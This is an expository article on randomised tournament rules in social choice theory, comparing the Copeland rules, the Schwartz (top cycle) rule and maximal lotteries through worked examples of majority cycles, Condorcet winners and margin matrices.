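# Randomised tournament rules: how maximal lotteries and the Copeland and Schwartz rules treat Condorcet winners and majority cycles

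## What is a randomised tournament rule, and why leave a winner to chance?

A randomised tournament rule uses the results of all the pairwise contests to give each competitor a probability of winning, then draws the winner according to those probabilities. The contests can be the matches of a round robin, in which every team plays every other team once, or the head-to-head majority votes between candidates in an election. These rules are part of social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision.

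If one competitor beats all the others, most people would declare that competitor the winner and see no need for chance. But there may be no such competitor, even when every contest has a clear result.

### Majorities that run in a circle

Suppose three voters are choosing among three candidates, a, b and c. Voter 1 ranks them a, b, c; voter 2 ranks them b, c, a; voter 3 ranks them c, a, b. The voters then vote on each pair of candidates.

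| Contest | Voter 1's choice | Voter 2's choice | Voter 3's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | a | b | a | a wins 2–1 |
| b against c | b | b | c | b wins 2–1 |
| c against a | a | c | c | c wins 2–1 |

So a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter ranks the candidates in a consistent order. This is the Condorcet paradox. Whoever wins, two of the three voters prefer the same other candidate. If a wins, for example, voters 2 and 3 both prefer c. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, regards this paradox as the root of the field's central impossibility results, including Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions.

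The majority graph has a point for each candidate and an arrow from x to y whenever more voters prefer x to y than y to x. In the example, it is a triangle whose arrows form a cycle. A tournament is a majority graph without ties, so exactly one arrow joins every pair of competitors. An odd number of voters with strict rankings always produces a tournament, because they cannot split evenly between two candidates. A round robin without draws also produces one, with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each match. Ding, Li and Wang (2026), in *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?*, start from the sporting version and define a tournament as the outcome of all the matches.

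A cycle is a chain of arrows that leads back to where it began. A Condorcet winner is a competitor that beats every other competitor in pairwise comparisons. There can be at most one, since two of them would have to beat each other.

The graph shows who beats whom, but not by how much. The majority margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. In the three-voter election every arrow has a margin of 1. Brandt gives a five-voter variant, with two ballots a b c, two ballots b c a and one ballot c a b. The triangle of arrows is the same, but b now beats c by four votes to one, a margin of 3, while the other two margins are still 1. One of the main differences between randomised rules is whether they distinguish these two elections.

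Even when every voter has a sensible ranking of the candidates, simple majority voting can produce any pattern of arrows in the majority graph. McGarvey (1953) proved this in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, and *Tournament Solutions*, by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, gives a proof that takes only a few lines. For each desired arrow from x to y, the proof adds two voters. One ranks x first, y second and then the remaining candidates in some order. The other ranks those remaining candidates first, in the reverse order, followed by x and then y. Both voters prefer x to y, but they disagree on every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel. The resulting graph has every desired arrow, each with a margin of exactly 2.

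With m candidates there are at most m(m − 1)/2 arrows, so at two voters per arrow, m(m − 1) voters are always enough, or twelve for four candidates. Adding one more voter cannot reverse an arrow with a margin of 2, so the construction also works for odd electorates. Later work by Stearns and by Erdős and Moser cut the required number to the order of m/log m, which is the lowest possible order. No fixed number of voters is therefore enough for every tournament. For example, three voters can make a triangle but not every larger tournament.

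Although cycles appear to be rare in large real elections, McGarvey's theorem shows that voters' preferences can produce any tournament. A rule for elections therefore needs an answer for every tournament, just as a rule for a round robin does.

### Why a symmetric cycle calls for a draw

Suppose a is the winner of the three-voter election under some rule. If we rename the candidates so that a becomes b, b becomes c, and c becomes a, the ballots a b c, b c a and c a b become b c a, c a b and a b c. These are the same three ballots in a different order.

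Two modest fairness conditions now conflict. Anonymity requires that the voters' identities make no difference, so shuffling the ballots cannot change the outcome and the rule must still name a. Neutrality requires that renaming the candidates renames the outcome in the same way, so the rule must now name b. No rule that always names a single winner can satisfy both conditions, but a lottery can. A lottery gives each competitor a probability of winning, with the probabilities summing to 1. The same renaming shows that a's probability must equal b's, and b's must equal c's, so each is one third.

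Brandt makes the point with an even smaller case, in which two voters disagree about two candidates. That looks like an ordinary tie, which one more voter would break. The triangle can survive an extra voter. With a thousand copies of each ballot, each of the three majorities is 2,000 to 1,000, so one more voter reverses none of them, and a neutral rule that uses only the majority graph still has to give each candidate a one-third chance of winning.

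A randomised tournament rule ignores information that can sometimes settle a cycle without a draw. In the five-voter variant the ballots are no longer symmetric, and Borda's rule, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, picks b with 6 points to a's 5. But Borda's rule can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. If three voters rank a b c and two rank b c a, then a beats both rivals by three votes to two, yet Borda's rule picks b by 7 points to 6. Other methods, such as ranked pairs, use the margins and still always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one. The extra information doesn't help in the three-voter election, where the margins and ballots are as symmetric as the arrows, and in a round robin the only information may be who won each match.

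One can also avoid chance by accepting some unfairness. An alphabetical tie-break violates neutrality, and a chair's casting vote violates anonymity. In practice, committees often draw lots anyway, and Brandt observes that the usual "deterministic" voting rules are deterministic only until a tie occurs. He also notes that Athenians chose officials by lot and widely regarded the practice as a mark of democracy.

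Chance can also help prevent strategic voting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that, with three or more possible winners, the only deterministic voting rules under which no voter can ever gain by voting dishonestly are dictatorships. Some randomised rules avoid this problem, though they have limits of their own.

### A set of winners or a set of chances

Much of the literature on tournaments does not include a random draw. It studies tournament solutions, usually defined as rules that return a non-empty set of competitors, all tied for first place. By the argument just given, every neutral solution must return all three competitors in a three-cycle, so someone else must then choose the winner.

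A randomised rule picks a single winner, and its probabilities add information that a set of possible winners does not contain. *Nonmanipulable Randomized Tournament Selections* (Altman and Kleinberg, 2010) describes a four-team tournament in which three randomised rules all give every team some chance of winning. The set of possible winners is therefore the same under all three, but the weakest team wins with probability 1/12 under two of the rules and 1/4 under the third.

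*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) treats a rule that chooses a set of winners as equivalent to one that returns every possible lottery over that set. On this view, a uniform draw among tied winners is one of infinitely many possible lotteries, so choosing it needs its own justification.

A lottery's probabilities can also be used without a draw, as shares of time, a budget or prize money. Three candidates locked in a cycle might each chair a committee for four months of the year. This choice affects how people will feel about the result. After a draw, one candidate has everything, and two of the three voters would prefer a particular rival. If the candidates share the office, there is no single winner for that majority to overturn.

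### Two requirements: Condorcet consistency and monotonicity

Social choice theorists compare rules using axioms, which are precise requirements that a rule either meets or breaks. Two axioms matter most for randomised tournament rules.

A rule is Condorcet consistent if a Condorcet winner, when there is one, wins with probability 1. For teams, this means that an undefeated team takes the title. Altman and Kleinberg motivate the requirement with the idea that a good rule should randomise only when there is some kind of tie for first place. However, it places no constraint on a tournament without a Condorcet winner. A rule that picks the undefeated team when there is one, and otherwise draws uniformly from the whole field, is Condorcet consistent, yet a team that lost every match could win under it.

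Monotonicity requires that a competitor's probability never fall when it gains support or wins a match it had lost. For voters, Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, define it by a change on one ballot. If a voter who ranks y immediately above x swaps the two, and the other ballots stay the same, x's probability must not go down. For teams, Ding and colleagues compare two tournaments that differ only in the match between i and j, and require that i's probability be at least as high in the tournament where i wins.

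The team version means that no team can improve its chances by deliberately losing a match. The format of the women's badminton doubles at the 2012 Olympic Games broke this principle. Four pairs that had already qualified for the knockout phase tried to lose their matches to avoid stronger opponents in the quarter-finals, and officials disqualified all four.

The three-voter election illustrates both axioms. If voter 2 changes the ballot b c a to b a c, moving a up one place, then a beats c by two votes to one and still beats b, so a becomes a Condorcet winner. Under a rule that is anonymous, neutral and Condorcet consistent, a's probability rises from one third to 1.

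When the number of voters is odd, the team version of monotonicity implies the voter version for any rule that uses only the majority graph. This is because swapping two neighbours on one ballot changes only one margin, by 2, and so reverses at most one arrow. For a rule that uses the margins, the voter version requires more. If the margin of a over b grows from 1 to 3, no arrow changes, but a's probability still must not fall.

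Set-valued rules also have a monotonicity axiom, but it requires only that a chosen competitor stay in the chosen set when it does better. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein describe it as "one of the weakest one could think of". A competitor whose chance dropped from one half to one tenth after an extra win would still be in the set, so results about monotonic sets do not automatically carry over to lotteries.

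### Three families and their names

The Copeland rules count how many contests each competitor has won and set its chances by that count. The Schwartz rule draws uniformly from the Schwartz set, which in a tournament is the top cycle, the smallest non-empty set whose members all beat everyone outside it. If one winner is drawn from a maximal lottery and another from any other lottery, a random voter is at least as likely to prefer the first as the second. One finds a maximal lottery by solving a game built on the majority comparisons.

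Two different lotteries are called the Copeland rule, and a theorem about one can be false of the other. In *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (2016), a Copeland rule is any rule whose winner always comes from the players with the most wins. The natural version is a uniform draw among those players, here called the top-score Copeland rule. Brandt, Lederer and Romen use "randomized Copeland rule" for a draw in which each candidate's probability is proportional to its pairwise wins, here called the proportional Copeland rule. Suppose that a beats b and c, and that b beats c. The top-score rule always picks a. The proportional rule picks a with probability two thirds and b with probability one third, so it is not Condorcet consistent.

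Maximal lotteries also come in an unweighted version, which uses only who beats whom, and a weighted version, which uses the size of each majority. Papers often label these C1-ML and C2-ML, after decision theorist Peter Fishburn's classification, in which C1 rules depend only on who beats whom. Altman and Kleinberg call the Schwartz rule the Top Cycle Rule.

The Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician and political philosopher, described majority cycles in 1785. The usual reference for counting pairwise wins is a 1951 paper by Arthur Copeland. The top cycle has several names because several people studied it, among them I. J. Good in 1971, John Smith in 1973 and the political scientist Thomas Schwartz in 1986.

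Germain Kreweras, a French mathematician, proposed the unweighted maximal lottery in a 1965 paper that grew out of seminars held in the early 1960s. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, introduced the weighted version, describing it as a lottery "socially as preferred as every other lottery". Brandl and Brandt report that political scientists, economists and mathematicians each rediscovered Kreweras's version independently between 1992 and 1995. Several authors also reinvented the proportional Copeland rule, apparently unaware that the economist Salvador Barberà had already described it.

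## How do the Copeland and Schwartz rules turn a majority graph into probabilities?

The Copeland rules and the Schwartz rule need only the majority graph, and their lotteries are simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose seven teams, a to g, play a round robin without draws. Each team beats every team that comes later in the alphabet, except that c beats a and e beats c.

| Team | Beats | Loses to | Wins |
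|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, d, e, f, g | c | 5 |
| b | c, d, e, f, g | a | 5 |
| c | a, d, f, g | b, e | 4 |
| d | e, f, g | a, b, c | 3 |
| e | c, f, g | a, b, d | 3 |
| f | g | a, b, c, d, e | 1 |
| g | nobody | everybody | 0 |

### Counting wins

A competitor's Copeland score is the number of rivals it beats plus half the number it ties with. In a round robin without draws, this score is its number of wins.

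A tie can be worth more or less than half a point. Ramon Llull, the philosopher who described counting pairwise wins in 1299, gave both tied candidates a full point. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein discuss a class of Copeland rules in which a tie earns some fixed amount between 0 and 1, and they think half a point is the most natural choice. One advantage of half a point is that every pair of competitors shares exactly one point, tied or not, so the scores of m competitors always add up to the number of pairs, m(m − 1)/2, which is 21 for seven teams.

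Teams a and b have the most wins, with five each, so the top-score Copeland rule picks each with probability one half. A team with s wins out of m − 1 matches needs m − 1 − s results reversed to become a Condorcet winner, so the top scorers are the teams that need the fewest reversals. Team a needs only its loss to c reversed, b needs only its loss to a reversed, and c needs two reversals.

The proportional Copeland rule turns the same scores directly into probabilities. Dividing each score by the total gives

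p(x) = 2 · (wins of x) / (m(m − 1)),

with each tie counting as half a win. In the example, a and b each get 5/21, c gets 4/21, d and e get 3/21 each, f gets 1/21 and g gets nothing. Brandt, Lederer and Romen write the formula as a sum over rivals, in which each rival that x beats adds 2/(m(m − 1)) to its probability and each rival it ties with adds half as much. Every contest thus carries the same small parcel of probability, 1/21 in this case, which goes to whoever wins it.

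The proportional rule is equivalent to a simpler procedure, which Altman and Kleinberg use to define it. The procedure picks two competitors at random and gives the title to the winner of their contest. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so each is drawn with probability 2/(m(m − 1)). Competitor x wins exactly when it is drawn with someone it beats, and the number of such pairs is its number of wins. Multiplying that number by the probability of each pair gives the formula above. If the two competitors are tied, a fair coin decides the winner, which accounts for the half point.

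A committee could therefore use the proportional rule without holding all the pairwise votes, by drawing two names at random and holding one majority vote between them. The rule's main weakness is that it chooses a Condorcet winner with probability only 2/m, because the Condorcet winner wins every vote it takes part in but is drawn with only that probability.

### The top cycle and the Schwartz rule

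Under the proportional rule, f can win the title even though it lost to five teams and beat only the team that lost every match. The Schwartz rule excludes f because it chooses only from the top cycle, the smallest non-empty set of teams that all beat every team outside the set.

Such a set always exists, because the whole field meets the condition trivially. The smallest such set is also unique. Suppose two sets D and E both meet the condition and neither contains the other. Then some team d is in D but not E, and some team e is in E but not D. Team d must beat e, because e is outside D, and e must beat d, because d is outside E, which is impossible. The sets that meet the condition are therefore nested, and the smallest is the top cycle.

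To find it, start with a competitor that has the highest Copeland score, add everyone who beats it, then add everyone who beats any of the newcomers, and continue until there is nobody left to add. Starting from a:

1. Only c beats a, so c joins.
2. Teams b and e beat c, so both join.
3. Only a beats b, but d beats e, so d joins.
4. Only a, b and c beat d, and they are already in.

The top cycle is {a, b, c, d, e}. Neither f nor g beats any of its members.

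The procedure starts inside the top cycle because a top scorer always belongs to it. If the top cycle has k members, each of them beats all m − k outsiders, while an outsider can beat only other outsiders and so has at most m − k − 1 wins. Every later addition also belongs to the top cycle, since anyone who beats a member must be a member. When the procedure stops, nobody outside the set beats anyone in it. In a tournament this means that everyone in the set beats everyone outside. The top cycle is the smallest such set, so the procedure has found all of it. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein note that the computation takes time proportional to the number of contests.

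Equivalently, the top cycle consists of the competitors that can reach every other competitor through a chain of wins. For example, team e lost to a but reaches it through c, because e beat c and c beat a. If the top cycle has only one member, that member is the Condorcet winner. The top cycle of a tournament can never have exactly two members, because one of them would beat the other and everyone else, and so would be the only member.

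The Schwartz rule draws uniformly from this set, so a, b, c, d and e each win with probability 1/5. When there is a Condorcet winner, the top cycle contains only that alternative, which wins with probability 1.

### Ties: the Smith set and the Schwartz set

With an even number of voters, two candidates can tie, and the top cycle then splits into two different sets. For example, a fourth voter who ranks a b c could join the three-voter election with ballots a b c, b c a and c a b. Then a beats b and b beats c, each by three votes to one, while a and c tie at two votes each.

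The Smith set keeps the original definition, so each member must beat every outsider rather than tie. The sets {a} and {a, b} both fail because a only ties with c. No other smaller set works either, so the Smith set is {a, b, c}.

The Schwartz set uses a weaker condition, under which a group qualifies if nobody outside it beats any of its members, with ties allowed. The set is the union of all qualifying groups that contain no smaller qualifying group. Nobody beats a, so {a} qualifies. Any qualifying group that contains b must also contain a, because a beats b, and any that contains c must also contain b, because b beats c. So {a} is the only minimal group, and the Schwartz set is {a}.

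*A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set* (2026) describes the same set as the union of the maximal strongly connected components. A strongly connected component is a cluster of candidates that can all reach one another along the arrows, and it is maximal if no arrow enters it from outside. A graph can have several maximal components. For example, if two candidates tie with each other and beat everyone else, each is a maximal component, and both belong to the Schwartz set.

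The two sets differ in whether a tie counts as a link in a chain. The Smith set contains every candidate that can reach all the others by steps that are wins or ties. In the four-voter election, c reaches a through their tie, and then b because a beats b. If only wins count, c reaches nobody. The Schwartz set always lies inside the Smith set, and the two are the same when there are no ties. Thomas Schwartz named the sets GETCHA and GOCHA, which, as *Split Cycle* (2020) explains, stand for "generalized top-choice assumption" and "generalized optimal choice axiom".

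A uniform draw from the Smith set would elect c with probability 1/3, although c beats nobody, whereas the Schwartz rule elects a with certainty. The Copeland scores are 1½ for a, 1 for b and ½ for c, so the top-score rule also elects a, while the proportional rule elects a, b and c with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

When there are ties, the top-score rule can give probability to a candidate outside the Schwartz set. Suppose p beats q, q beats both r and s, r beats s, and p ties with r and s. Nobody beats p, and the Schwartz set is {p}. But p and q both have a Copeland score of 2, so the top-score rule gives each a probability of one half. The result also depends on how many points a tie earns. If ties earned nothing, q would win alone with 2 points to p's 1, and under Llull's full point p would win alone with 3 points to q's 2. In a tournament, which has no ties, a top scorer is always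 in the top cycle.

### Two other ways to draw from the top cycle

Altman and Kleinberg describe two alternatives to drawing a winner uniformly from the top cycle. Both procedures always pick a member of the top cycle without ever computing the set.

The iterative Condorcet rule checks whether some candidate beats all the others still in the running. If so, that candidate wins, and if not, the rule removes one of the remaining candidates at random and checks again. Suppose the rule first removes f in the seven-team example. Teams a, b, c, d and e have each still lost to some remaining team, so none of them wins yet. If the rule removes c next, a has lost to none of the remaining teams and wins.

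The randomised voting caterpillar puts the candidates in a random order. The first two meet, the winner meets the third, and so on, and the winner of the last contest is elected. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein describe a similar procedure used in parliaments and committees, the amendment procedure, in which the status quo faces one amendment after another. The caterpillar differs in that its agenda is random. In a three-cycle, the candidate who comes last always wins, because that candidate beats the winner of the first contest. Each candidate has a one-third chance of coming last, and so a one-third chance of being elected.

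Neither procedure can elect anyone outside the top cycle. Under the iterative Condorcet rule, an outsider could win only after every member of the top cycle had been removed. This can't happen, because the last remaining member would beat all the remaining outsiders. It would then be the Condorcet winner, and the rule would elect it.

The caterpillar always selects a member of the top cycle. Members lose only to other members, so after the first of them plays, the reigning winner is always a member.

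Every member of the top cycle has some chance under both procedures, because each one starts a chain of wins that runs through all the others. For example, e beats c, c beats a, a beats b, and b beats d. If the caterpillar happens to take the teams in the reverse order, d, b, a, c, e, followed by f and g, each newcomer beats the reigning winner until e takes over, and e then beats f and g. The same chain lets e win under the iterative Condorcet rule. If the rule happens to remove g, f, d, b and a in that order, no team is unbeaten until only c and e remain, and e wins.

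Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue (2024), in *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities*, prove that under the Schwartz rule, the iterative Condorcet rule and the caterpillar, teams outside the top cycle not only have no chance of winning but also have no effect on the other teams' chances. If f and g withdraw, the probabilities of the other five teams stay the same. This holds for the Schwartz rule because the top cycle does not change. For the other two rules, removing f and g from a random order leaves a random order of the remaining five, and their absence never changes who wins.

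Pennock and colleagues call this property dominant sub-tournament consistency. Some sensible formats lack it, such as a random knockout bracket. With four strong teams, a team that can beat only one of the other three can never win, because it needs two victories. If four weak teams join, it can win by meeting weak opponents until the final and then facing the one strong team it can beat.

The top-score Copeland rule also passes this test in a tournament, since every member of the top cycle loses the same number of wins when teams outside the cycle withdraw. The proportional rule fails it. If f and g, which are outside the top cycle, withdraw, a's probability rises from 5/21 to 3/10, while e's falls from 1/7 to 1/10 because two of e's three wins were against f and g.

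### What each rule ignores

A Copeland score counts how many rivals a competitor has beaten, regardless of which ones. Teams d and e each have three wins, including wins over f and g. Team d's third win is over e, and e's is over c, which is the stronger opponent, with four wins to e's three. Both Copeland rules still treat d and e alike. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein mention a remedy, which is to add up the Copeland scores of the rivals that a competitor has beaten. By this second-order score, e has 5 points (4 from c and 1 from f) and d has 4 (3 from e and 1 from f). It also separates the joint leaders, with 12 points for a and 11 for b. Repeating the calculation with each new set of scores leads to the Kendall–Wei method.

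The Schwartz rule ignores the results of matches between members of the top cycle. Teams a and d have the same one-in-five chance, although a won five matches, including the one against d, and d won three. How much information this discards depends on the size of the top cycle, which can be very large. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026) applies the top cycle to the problem of allocating objects among people who vote between whole allocations. With five or more people, the top cycle always contains one, two, all but two, all but one, or all of the possible allocations. A uniform draw from it therefore either picks from at most two allocations or hardly differs from a uniform draw over all of them.

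The Copeland rules and the Schwartz rule also ignore the size of majorities. Suppose 50 voters rank a b c, 26 rank c a b and 25 rank b c a. Candidate a beats b by 76 votes to 25, b beats c by 75 to 26, and c beats a by 51 to 50. If one voter moved a above c, a would be a Condorcet winner. All three rules still give each candidate a probability of one third, as any neutral rule that uses only the majority graph must.

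The Schwartz rule can give a candidate the same chance of winning as another candidate whom every voter prefers, because the top cycle may include both. *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (2021) identifies the inclusion of such candidates as the top cycle's main disadvantage.

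## How does a maximal lottery share out the chances in a cycle?

When three candidates form a cycle, the Copeland and Schwartz rules give each a one-third chance of winning, however large or small the majorities are. A maximal lottery is found by comparing whole lotteries, and this comparison can take the size of every majority into account.

### From margins to lotteries

The calculation starts from a table of majority margins. In the five-voter election, two voters rank a b c, two rank b c a and one ranks c a b. Each entry below is the row candidate's margin over the column candidate.

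| | over a | over b | over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| margin of a | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| margin of b | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| margin of c | 1 | −3 | 0 |

This table is the margin matrix, M. It is skew-symmetric, meaning the entry for x against y is minus the entry for y against x.

Suppose a committee draws one candidate from a lottery p and, independently, another from a lottery q. The pair x, y comes up with probability p(x) · q(y), and x's margin over y is M(x, y). Adding up over all pairs gives what Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, call the expected majority margin:

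pᵀMq = the sum of p(x) · M(x, y) · q(y) over all x and y.

A lottery p is maximal if the expected margin pᵀMq is at least 0 for every lottery q. Dividing this margin by the number of voters gives the probability that a random voter prefers the draw from p, minus the probability that the voter prefers the draw from q. A random voter is therefore at least as likely to prefer the draw from a maximal lottery as the draw from any other lottery.

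There are infinitely many lotteries q, but p only needs to be tested against each single candidate. The expected margin against q is an average of the margins against individual candidates, weighted by q, so it cannot be negative if none of those margins is. In the five-voter election, the uniform lottery fails this test against b because its margin is 1 when it draws a, 0 when it draws b and −3 when it draws c, which averages −2/3.

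This averaging over voters differs from a majority vote between two lotteries. In the three-voter election with ballots a b c, b c a and c a b, the uniform lottery is maximal. Suppose q gives 0.3 to a, 0.5 to b and 0.2 to c. Voters 1 and 2 are each slightly more likely to prefer the draw from q to the draw from the uniform lottery than the reverse, so q would win a vote by two to one. But voter 3 loses exactly as much from the change as the other two gain together, so the expected margin is 0. Brandt notes that when there is no Condorcet winner, some majority can overturn any lottery in a vote of this kind. A maximal lottery guarantees that, against any other lottery, the expected number of voters who prefer its draw is at least the expected number who prefer the other draw.

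### A game between two parties

The same condition describes good play in a game between two parties, Red and Blue. Each party names a candidate without knowing the other's choice, and its payoff is its candidate's majority margin over the other's, so one party's gain is the other's loss. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) uses the name Condorcet game for a version in which each party's payoff is the share of voters it wins, or one half if both name the same candidate. The payoffs then add up to 1 instead of 0, which doesn't change how a party should play.

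If the majorities form a cycle, a party that chooses its candidate predictably can be beaten, because its rival can name a candidate that a majority prefers. A party does better to choose at random, and a maximal lottery is a random choice that never loses on average, whatever the other party does.

Such a lottery always exists. Suppose Red must announce its lottery p before Blue replies with q. Blue will pick the reply that is worst for Red, so the most Red can secure is

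max over p of (min over q of pᵀMq).

If Blue has to announce first, Red can secure

min over q of (max over p of pᵀMq).

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, shows that these two amounts equal a common value v. The game is the same for both parties, so Blue also gets v when it announces first, and Red then gets −v. But by the theorem, Red gets v whoever announces first. So v = −v, which makes v equal to 0. Some lottery p therefore has an expected margin of at least 0 against every q. *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons* (Brandt, 2022) gives this argument in one line of algebra for any kind of pairwise comparison, so the entries of M can also come from the probabilities that one team beats another.

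A linear program, which maximises a quantity subject to linear constraints, finds the lottery. The unknowns are the probabilities and a number v, and the program makes v as large as possible while keeping p's expected margin against each candidate at least v. The probabilities must be non-negative and sum to 1. The largest possible v is always 0, and the probabilities that achieve it form a maximal lottery. Because the margins are whole numbers, some solution always has probabilities that are exact fractions. Computing time grows only polynomially with the number of candidates, although Brandt points out that this is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time.

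### The formula for three candidates

For a three-cycle, nobody needs a computer. Suppose a beats b by x votes, b beats c by y votes and c beats a by z votes. A maximal lottery p must pass three tests:

- against a: z · p(c) − x · p(b) ≥ 0
- against b: x · p(a) − y · p(c) ≥ 0
- against c: y · p(b) − z · p(a) ≥ 0

Multiply the left-hand sides by y, z and x respectively and add them up. Everything cancels, and the sum is 0. Numbers that are all at least 0 can add up to 0 only if each of them is 0, so all three tests hold with equality. The probabilities of a, b and c are then in the ratio y : z : x, and

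p = (y, z, x) / (x + y + z).

Each candidate's chance is therefore proportional to the margin in the contest that it does not take part in.

| Election | a over b | b over c | c over a | p(a) | p(b) | p(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 abc, 1 bca, 1 cab | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 abc, 2 bca, 1 cab | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 48 abc, 3 bca, 49 cab | 94 | 2 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.94 |

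In the five-voter election, b's big win over c benefits a. A party that names c risks a heavy defeat by b, so both parties seldom name c. Only c beats a, so naming a becomes fairly safe. A party that names b seldom gains from b's large margin, because its rival seldom names c. As b's margin over c grows from 1 to 3, b's chance falls from 1/3 to 1/5, so the weighted maximal lottery violates monotonicity.

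In the 100-voter election, a beats b by 97 votes to 3, b beats c by 51 to 49, and c beats a by 52 to 48. The rival party names c most of the time, and a party that names b against c wins by 2 votes, while one that names a loses by 4. This is why a gets only half of b's chance even though 97 voters prefer a to b. The weighted lottery sensibly picks c almost every time, since c is the closest of the three to being a Condorcet winner, but the way it divides the remaining 6% between a and b is harder to defend to the voters.

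A cycle can also give a chance to a candidate that had none. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example with three voters and two candidates, A and B. A beats B by two votes to one, so A has probability 1. A third candidate, C, then enters, beats A and loses to B. B's chance rises from 0 to 1/3, although no voter changes their ranking of A and B.

### How much should the size of a majority count?

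Peter Fishburn's 1984 proposal covers a family of rules, each of which rescales the margins with a function τ before solving the game. The function must never decrease as the margin grows, and it must satisfy τ(−k) = −τ(k) so that the matrix stays skew-symmetric. By convention, τ(1) = 1.

The two main members are the simplest. If τ leaves every margin unchanged, the result is the weighted maximal lottery. If τ replaces every positive margin with 1 and every negative margin with −1, the result is the unweighted version. With the weighted version, a random voter is at least as likely to prefer the lottery's draw to a draw from any rival lottery as to prefer the rival draw. With the unweighted version, the lottery's draw wins a majority vote against the rival draw at least as often as it loses.

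In a three-cycle, τ(x), τ(y) and τ(z) take the place of x, y and z. In *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, Brandl, Brandt and Stricker work this out for the five-voter election, where a gets τ(3)/(τ(3) + 2) and b and c get 1/(τ(3) + 2) each. In the unweighted version, τ(3) = 1 and each candidate gets 1/3. In the weighted version, τ(3) = 3 and a gets 3/5. If the margins were cubed, a would get 27/29, because a steeper function gives more weight to the largest majority.

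In the 100-voter election, the unweighted lottery gives b a chance of 1/3, compared with 0.04 under the weighted lottery. But the unweighted lottery needs less information, and it is the only version available for a round robin that records only wins and losses. The two lotteries differ less in practice than this example suggests, because Brandl and colleagues found in simulations that the weighted lottery also depends mostly on who beats whom, and that exact margins matter only between a few crucial candidates.

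The two versions can still disagree completely. Brandl and colleagues cite an example by Bhaskar Dutta and Jean-François Laslier in which no candidate has a positive chance under both. Six candidates are enough to build one:

| Candidate | Beats by 3 votes | Beats by 1 vote |
|---|---|---|
| a | nobody | b, e, f |
| b | nobody | c, d, f |
| c | nobody | a, d, e |
| d | a | e |
| e | b | f |
| f | c | d |

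The unweighted maximal lottery gives a, b and c one third each, because they form a cycle and each of d, e and f loses to two of them and beats only one. The weighted maximal lottery gives d, e and f one third each. They also form a cycle, and their average margin against a, for instance, is 1/3 of a vote, since d beats a by 3 votes while e and f each lose to a by 1.

A set of ranked ballots can produce these margins, or any other table of odd margins. One voter's ranking makes every margin 1 or −1, and each pair of voters added by McGarvey's construction changes one chosen margin by 2 and leaves the others alone.

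### Why an odd electorate has only one maximal lottery

If the number of voters is odd and nobody's ranking contains ties, every margin between two candidates is an odd number. There is then exactly one maximal lottery, and it gives an odd number of candidates a positive chance of winning. The same is true of the unweighted version in any tournament, because it replaces every margin with 1 or −1, which are both odd.

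The proof uses a parity argument. If p and p′ are maximal lotteries, possibly the same one, neither can have a negative expected margin over the other. The two margins are each other's negatives, so both are 0. Since p's margin against every candidate is at least 0, it must be exactly 0 against each candidate that p′ might draw.

An equal mixture of p and p′ is also maximal, and the set S of candidates it can draw contains everyone who has a chance under p or p′. By the previous step, p and p′ both have a margin of 0 against every member of S, so both solve the same system of equations, whose coefficients are the margins within S.

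A system like this has only the all-zero solution if the determinant of its matrix is not 0. For a matrix of whole numbers, whether the determinant is odd or even depends only on which entries are odd, so replacing every odd margin by 1 doesn't change whether the determinant is odd or even. If S has k members, the new matrix has 0 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else, and its determinant is k − 1 or −(k − 1). If k were even, this determinant would be odd, so the original determinant would also be odd and could not be 0. All the probabilities would then be zero, which is impossible because they sum to 1. So k is odd.

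When k is odd, removing any one member of S gives a matrix of even size with a non-zero determinant. The solution is therefore unique up to multiplication by a constant. Since the probabilities in p and in p′ both sum to 1, p and p′ are the same lottery.

Brandt credits the result for tournaments to David Fisher and Jennifer Ryan and, independently, to Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton, who later extended it to all odd margins. An even electorate can have several maximal lotteries, but this is rare when the electorate is large, and the 100-voter election above has only one. Brandl and Brandt observe that adding any one voter to an even electorate leaves exactly one maximal lottery, because the number of voters becomes odd. Plurality and Borda's rule lack this property. Under plurality, a tie between two candidates remains if the new voter ranks a third first. Under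 Borda's rule, the new ballot can break the tie but create another between one of the two and a third candidate.

### Which candidates have a chance

The candidates with a positive chance under a tournament's unweighted maximal lottery form its bipartisan set, a name that the game theorist Roger Myerson proposed. The corresponding set for the weighted lottery is usually called the essential set.

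Both sets lie inside the top cycle. Suppose a lottery p gives some probability to outsiders. If p draws only outsiders, any member of the top cycle beats it, so p is not maximal. Otherwise, let q be p conditional on drawing a member of the top cycle. When p draws a member, it draws from the same distribution as q, so the expected margin is 0. When p draws an outsider, q's draw beats it. So q has a positive expected margin over p, and p is again not maximal.

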